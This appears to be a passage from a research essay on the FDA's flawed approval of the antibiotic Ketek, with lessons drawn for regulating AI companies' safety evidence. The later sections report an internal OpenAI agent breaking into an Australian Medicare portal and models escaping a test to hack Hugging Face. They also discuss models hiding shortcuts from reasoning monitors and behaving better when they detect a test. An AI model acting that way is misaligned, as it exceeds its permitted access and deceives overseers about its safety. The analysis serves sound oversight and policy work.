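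Republican staff of the Senate Committee on Finance asked FDA managers and reviewers to name another new antibiotic, besides Ketek, whose safety assessment had rested mainly on foreign post-marketing reports of side effects. Nobody could, and the staff called such heavy reliance on these reports unprecedented. FDA guidance treats them as a secondary source of safety data. The agency has rules for approving a drug mainly on foreign clinical trials, but it had none for relying mainly on foreign side-effect reports.

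The reports reached the FDA through Aventis, whose monitoring had just failed in Study 3014. The FDA had already sent back the company's first set as incomplete. Ross testified that the agency then approved Ketek without verifying the integrity of the foreign data. FDA inspectors can check a trial's records against a doctor's patient files, but they cannot recover cases that doctors never reported.

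### Pressure on reviewers

Ross finished his memorandum on the second round of review in September 2003. In it he doubted that the FDA could approve Ketek for sinusitis and bronchitis even with more safety data, because those infections usually clear up on their own and doctors had many other antibiotics. He thought the agency could approve the drug for pneumonia if further data supported its safety.

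According to Ross, Soreth called him into her office a couple of weeks later and asked him to soften the memorandum to give Goldberger and his deputy "more wiggle room". Ross changed the passage on sinusitis and bronchitis because colleagues had warned him that she might retaliate. He described the request in an email to Goldberger's associate director but got no reply. On 16 March 2004, two weeks before the approval, he put the original memorandum in an electronic archive with a note explaining what had happened.

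Soreth told the *Wall Street Journal* that she had not ordered the change. If Ross "felt strongly, he was free to keep it", she said. She also said that his review did not cover the company's final submission. Her denial does not fully contradict his account, since a manager can ask for a change without ordering it. The email and the archived original show that Ross objected at the time, about two years before Ketek became a scandal, but they do not prove what Soreth said in her office.

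The memorandum is less informative about the approval as a whole. Both versions left open approval for pneumonia, so even the original did not call for keeping Ketek off the market. Ross's doubts about the other two uses look sound in hindsight, because the FDA withdrew its approval of both in 2007 for much the same reasons.

Ross did not object to managers overruling reviewers. He described a case in which a reviewer wanted to reject a cancer drug, but a division director approved it and explained why in a memorandum. Anyone could read both opinions and see who was responsible for the decision. If a manager instead persuades the reviewer to rewrite the review, the disagreement disappears from the file. FDA regulations require staff to record such disagreements.

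Ross said that others had also come under pressure. The medical reviewer who recommended approval in the third round told him about being instructed not to look at the company's records on the fraud. Ross had no other source for this. He also cited Grassley's findings that the trial's statistical reviewer had to present its results to the advisory committee despite his objections.

A 2006 survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists suggests the problem went beyond Ketek. Of the 997 FDA scientists who responded, 18.4% said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions. Scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

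In June 2006, after the press had reported the fraud, von Eschenbach spoke to a meeting of reviewers and managers. Ross recalled him comparing the FDA to a football team and saying he would trade anyone who discussed Ketek's problems outside the agency. Von Eschenbach told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he had meant to encourage vigorous debate inside the FDA and regretted any misunderstanding. That November, after Ross had decided to leave, von Eschenbach sent staff a memorandum that he said addressed their right to speak to Congress.

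### The criminal investigators' warning

In July 2003, nine months before the approval, criminal investigators briefed FDA managers on their suspicions about Aventis. Ross said the investigators recommended a task force to find out whether the fraud extended across the trial, and the managers did nothing. The Senate Committee on Finance confirmed most of this. It found that the lead agent had recommended the task force to his supervisors and to directors in the drug center. The FDA did not form one, and the center did not follow up.

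The reason is less clear. Ross found it inconceivable that the managers he had named could have made such a decision alone, and he suspected the FDA's Office of Chief Counsel, though he called this speculation. The Senate's findings suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that each office could assume another was responsible. The agent's supervisors thought senior FDA management would deal with the matter once they had referred it, and the FDA had no system for tracking investigators' recommendations and no formal policy on who should act on them. This does not excuse the drug center's directors, who had heard the recommendation and still had to decide whether to trust the company's data.

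Grassley spent about 18 months trying to interview that agent, Robert West. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, refused, saying that his work concerned a criminal investigation. It offered a more senior agent, who had read only a small part of the file and could not give dates for many of the events. Ross said West was willing to talk. The Senate committee got access to him in late 2007, after the FDA closed its investigation of the company.

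The committee had also subpoenaed documents in May 2006. The department said it had made millions of pages available, but hundreds of the pages it delivered showed only the number of pages removed. It did not list what it was withholding or explain why. Grassley told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the FDA had blacked out parts of one of his own letters. Congress's researchers told him that the department had no legal basis for its refusals.

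Secrecy left the Senate's findings incomplete, even though its staff interviewed 26 current and former FDA officials. The secrecy does not prove wrongdoing, and an agency can have good reasons to protect a criminal case.

### A "culture of approval"

Ross blamed what he called a culture of approval. The drug industry pays fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency works to deadlines. According to Ross, the easiest way to meet a deadline was to approve the drug without raising too many questions. Managers also feared being accused of delaying new medicines, and Jenkins wanted fewer applications to go through several rounds of review.

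Ross's explanation fits only part of the review's history. An agency determined to approve the drug no matter what could have done so in January 2003, when its advisers voted in favor. It better fits the third round, when the agency could no longer rely on its main safety trial and accepted weaker evidence instead of asking for a new trial.

Powers, the FDA's former lead officer for antimicrobial drugs, gave an explanation more specific to antibiotics. Large companies were leaving the field because a drug taken for a few days earns less than one taken for life. The FDA was under pressure not to discourage the companies that remained, and it had already approved many antibiotics on similar evidence. Powers thought managers were reluctant to reopen those decisions.

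Ross proposed four reforms in his written answers:

- Congress should require and pay for reliable data on drugs already on sale, so that the FDA would depend less on voluntary reports.
- An independent drug safety office should regulate drugs after approval, instead of the office that had approved them.
- Managers who coerce reviewers should face criminal liability, and so should senior managers who fail to investigate and discipline them.
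- The FDA should publish all its reviews immediately after a decision, leaving out only confidential manufacturing details.

Congress adopted parts of the first and last proposals in September 2007, when it passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The act required the FDA to build a system for monitoring drug safety through large sets of health records. It also gave the agency power to require safety studies and label changes after approval. For drugs with new active ingredients, the FDA now has to publish its review file within 30 days of approval, including a summary of disagreements within the review team.

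The act also bars managers from altering a scientific review once it is final. That rule might not have helped Ross, who had not yet signed off on his memorandum when, by his account, Soreth asked him to soften it. Congress did not make coercion of reviewers a crime.

The FDA put a safety director in each review division instead of creating an independent safety office. Von Eschenbach had opposed a separate office because he thought that the people who study a drug's benefits and those who study its harms should work together. Grassley had argued for more separation because officials who approved a drug have a conflict of interest when they judge whether the approval was a mistake, an objection that still applies to the FDA's arrangement.

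FDA staff told Senate investigators they had also learned from Ketek that advisory committees should hear from dissenting reviewers, that committees should not meet until the agency has resolved doubts about a trial's data, and that reviewers and investigators should communicate better. Grassley wrote in December 2007 that the FDA had adopted or was adopting some of these lessons. The 2007 act set no standard for when foreign side-effect reports could replace a failed safety trial.

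## What the case can show about safety data supplied by AI companies

No published work appears to use Ketek in an argument about AI. People who argue for or against an "FDA for AI" tend to discuss the agency as a whole or cite other drugs. Applying Ketek to AI is therefore an argument still to be tested. It doesn't depend on any AI company having committed fraud.

### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

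*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The regulator can insist on good tests because it has the power to refuse. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Aventis had that reason but still submitted Study 3014 without mentioning its doubts about the largest site.

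Carpenter and Ezell think this system fits AI poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers and customers can alter a model after it is tested. A failed drug does little harm if it sits unused, but thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it. Regulators might see only some of a company's tests, and nobody can yet put probabilities on many of the harms. They contrast these harms with liver damage from drugs, which regulators know how to define and measure. Liver damage was the harm at issue with Ketek, and FDA reviewers knew by 2001 to watch for it, but the agency still had no reliable estimate of the risk when it approved the drug.

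In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposed a full approval scheme for the most capable models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before a large training run. During training, the regulator would list its requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would allow release only after someone had verified the experiments and checked the results against the list.

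Agreeing on the tests in advance would not have prevented the fraud in Study 3014, because the FDA had already set many of the study's terms. Verification might have prevented it, but the FAA's record on verification is mixed. Salvador notes that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010. That count excludes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people after the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

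AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more favourable to the FDA. It argues that drug companies produce evidence because they can't sell drugs without it, while large AI companies can budget for fines. It also values the FDA's own analysis of company data, which sometimes contradicts the company's, and describes doctors, insurers and whistleblowers as a further check when the agency's review is not rigorous enough. Ketek supports this last point, since doctors at one medical centre drew attention to the liver injuries and a former reviewer testified about the fraud. In AI, few people have both a doctor's duty to the person at risk and the training to recognize the harm.

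The opposing case is that requiring approval for AI models would do more harm than good. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, responded to Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, who had said the administration might hold back advanced models until they were "proven safe". The essay's main example is propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. By the estimates the essay cites, delays to this class of drug led to thousands of deaths a year. Officials take the blame for a harmful drug, but rarely for deaths that a delayed drug would have prevented. AI models may last only 10 to 15 months before better ones replace them, so a long review could use up much of a model's useful life. Large companies could also afford review more easily than start-ups.

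The harm from a delay depends on the product. Ketek reached Europe almost three years before the United States, and Americans probably lost little by waiting, because they had other antibiotics for the same infections. During the delay, the FDA also received reports from 3.7 million uses abroad. If a company releases an AI model everywhere on the same day, regulators have no earlier use abroad to learn from. The essay supports voluntary testing instead of approval, but voluntary testing depends just as much on honest and complete data.

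### What companies must tell governments

President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), and most of what has replaced it is voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework under which companies can submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release.

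In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters story, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). They also promised to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 for their internal controls, which are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

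*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

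States have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

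| | California (SB 53, as signed in 2025) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular disclosure | Public safety framework and a report on each new model; summaries of internal-use risks to the state | Public safety framework | Safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
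| Penalty for false statements | Up to $1 million per violation, with an exception for good faith | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Employees who report problems | Protection for staff who assess or manage the most serious risks | No separate protection; general state labour law | EU whistleblower law; companies that sign the code promise not to retaliate |

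SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under the law so far.

Its protection for employees is also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people the law covers. It protects certain employees of the developer, but not contractors. Ann Marie Cisneros, who found the forged consent forms in Gadsden, worked for a contractor. Someone in her position at an AI auditing firm would need protection from other laws.

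### Who produces the evidence and who can check it

Aventis produced the evidence on Ketek and also paid PPD, the firm that monitored the trial, and the board that protected its patients. AI companies likewise produce most of the evidence about their models, and under the accord they will choose and pay their auditors. PPD found many of the problems in Gadsden, but its contract left contact with the FDA to Aventis. This suggests that whom an auditor reports to matters as much as its skill. An AI auditor that reports only to its client could find a serious problem without the government learning of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups have asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent.

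The FDA could compare trial records with patients' files and refuse to approve the drug. US authorities have no comparable legal powers over AI models, although Hashim and colleagues think the Trump administration's current approach already works much like licensing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. But the law provides for no routine inspections. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers and can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to withdraw it.

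In one respect, AI evidence is easier to check than drug evidence. Repeating Study 3014 would have meant recruiting another 24,000 patients, but an outsider with access to an AI model can rerun many of the company's tests. A company that made up its scores would therefore run a real risk of being caught.

But outsiders need access to the same version of the model to rerun a test, and that version may be unreleased. They also can't rerun a test they have never heard of or an incident that took place inside the company. They would need the company's logs to check those, the closest equivalent to patients' files. The logs can be enormous. OpenAI's search for past incidents in 2026 covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so an inspector would have to rely on samples or software.

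### When a company must report a problem

That search turned up a breach of an Australian government website. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

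- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
- The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that.
- The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, reported it and offered a briefing, so this was not a case of fraud. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or for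 refusing independent checks.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the later delay, because the clock starts once the company knows about the incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the 15 days allowed by California's SB 53 would have run out on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the law probably did not apply, because it treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if someone is killed or injured. Any report would also have gone to California, not Australia. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found the same gap in another OpenAI case. After its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

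These deadlines apply to incidents, but in the Ketek case Aventis doubted its own data and had no clear duty to report those doubts. An AI company that began to distrust its safety tests might also have no incident to report. Bans on misleading statements would help only if the company then made a misleading claim and the authorities could prove it.

### When the main evidence fails

The main evidence about an AI model could be misleading even if no one committed fraud. Developers often look for bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Suppose a company accidentally penalized a model during training for mentioning shortcuts in that reasoning. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and anyone who read only the reasoning could conclude that it had improved.

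Outsiders would struggle to find such a mistake without access to the training records, so they would depend on the company to notice and report it.

Accurate test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Some models have shown signs of detecting tests, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave better in tests than in actual use.

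Suppose a model completes 1,000 test cases without misbehaving. By the rule of three, this would normally rule out a misbehaviour rate above about 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of the cases, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are informative, and they rule out only a rate above about 7%. The 960 cases would inflate the sample much as invented patients inflated Study 3014, although nobody had falsified anything. This is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Rerunning the test would not help, because the model would probably suspect a test again.

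When Study 3014 failed, the FDA relied mainly on foreign side-effect reports. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that David Graham, the FDA safety scientist, told the agency's advisers in December 2006 that this was "an example of lowering the bar". AI regulators have no agreed standard for substitute evidence either. The EU code requires companies to update their reports when something seriously undermines the case for a model's safety, but it does not specify what substitute evidence would be good enough.

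Carpenter and Ezell discuss several ways to supplement ordinary tests, including studying a model's internal workings and observing it in realistic settings. Records of past incidents could help too, but as with the foreign reports on Ketek, a short list may mean either that the product is safe or that nobody has looked carefully. For example, the Medicare breach would not have been on any list before OpenAI searched its old records.

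### Two readings of Ketek

One reading of the Ketek case is that regulators need evidence the company does not control. Aventis's checks failed to keep the Gadsden data out of its application, and the FDA had to use its own investigators to establish the fraud. On this reading, AI regulators need their own evaluators, access to logs, and a way to hear from employees and contractors without going through the company. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this among the three federal proposals.

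The case also shows that even a regulator with strong powers can fail. The FDA kept the signs of fraud from its advisers, and it accepted weaker evidence when the trial failed. More inspectors would not have solved either problem. An AI regulator with full access to a company's records could make the same mistakes if its managers kept bad news from outside advisers or had no standard for what evidence could replace a failed test.

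The FDA's powers did have some effect on Ketek, though opponents of approval could use this second reading to argue that an FDA for AI would add delay without much protection. The agency refused to approve the drug in 2001 and again in 2003, and Aventis ran Study 3014 only because the first refusal called for more safety data. If the FDA had lacked the power to refuse, Aventis could have sold Ketek in the United States based on its original trials, and the agency would have had no application to hold up while it inspected the practice in Gadsden.
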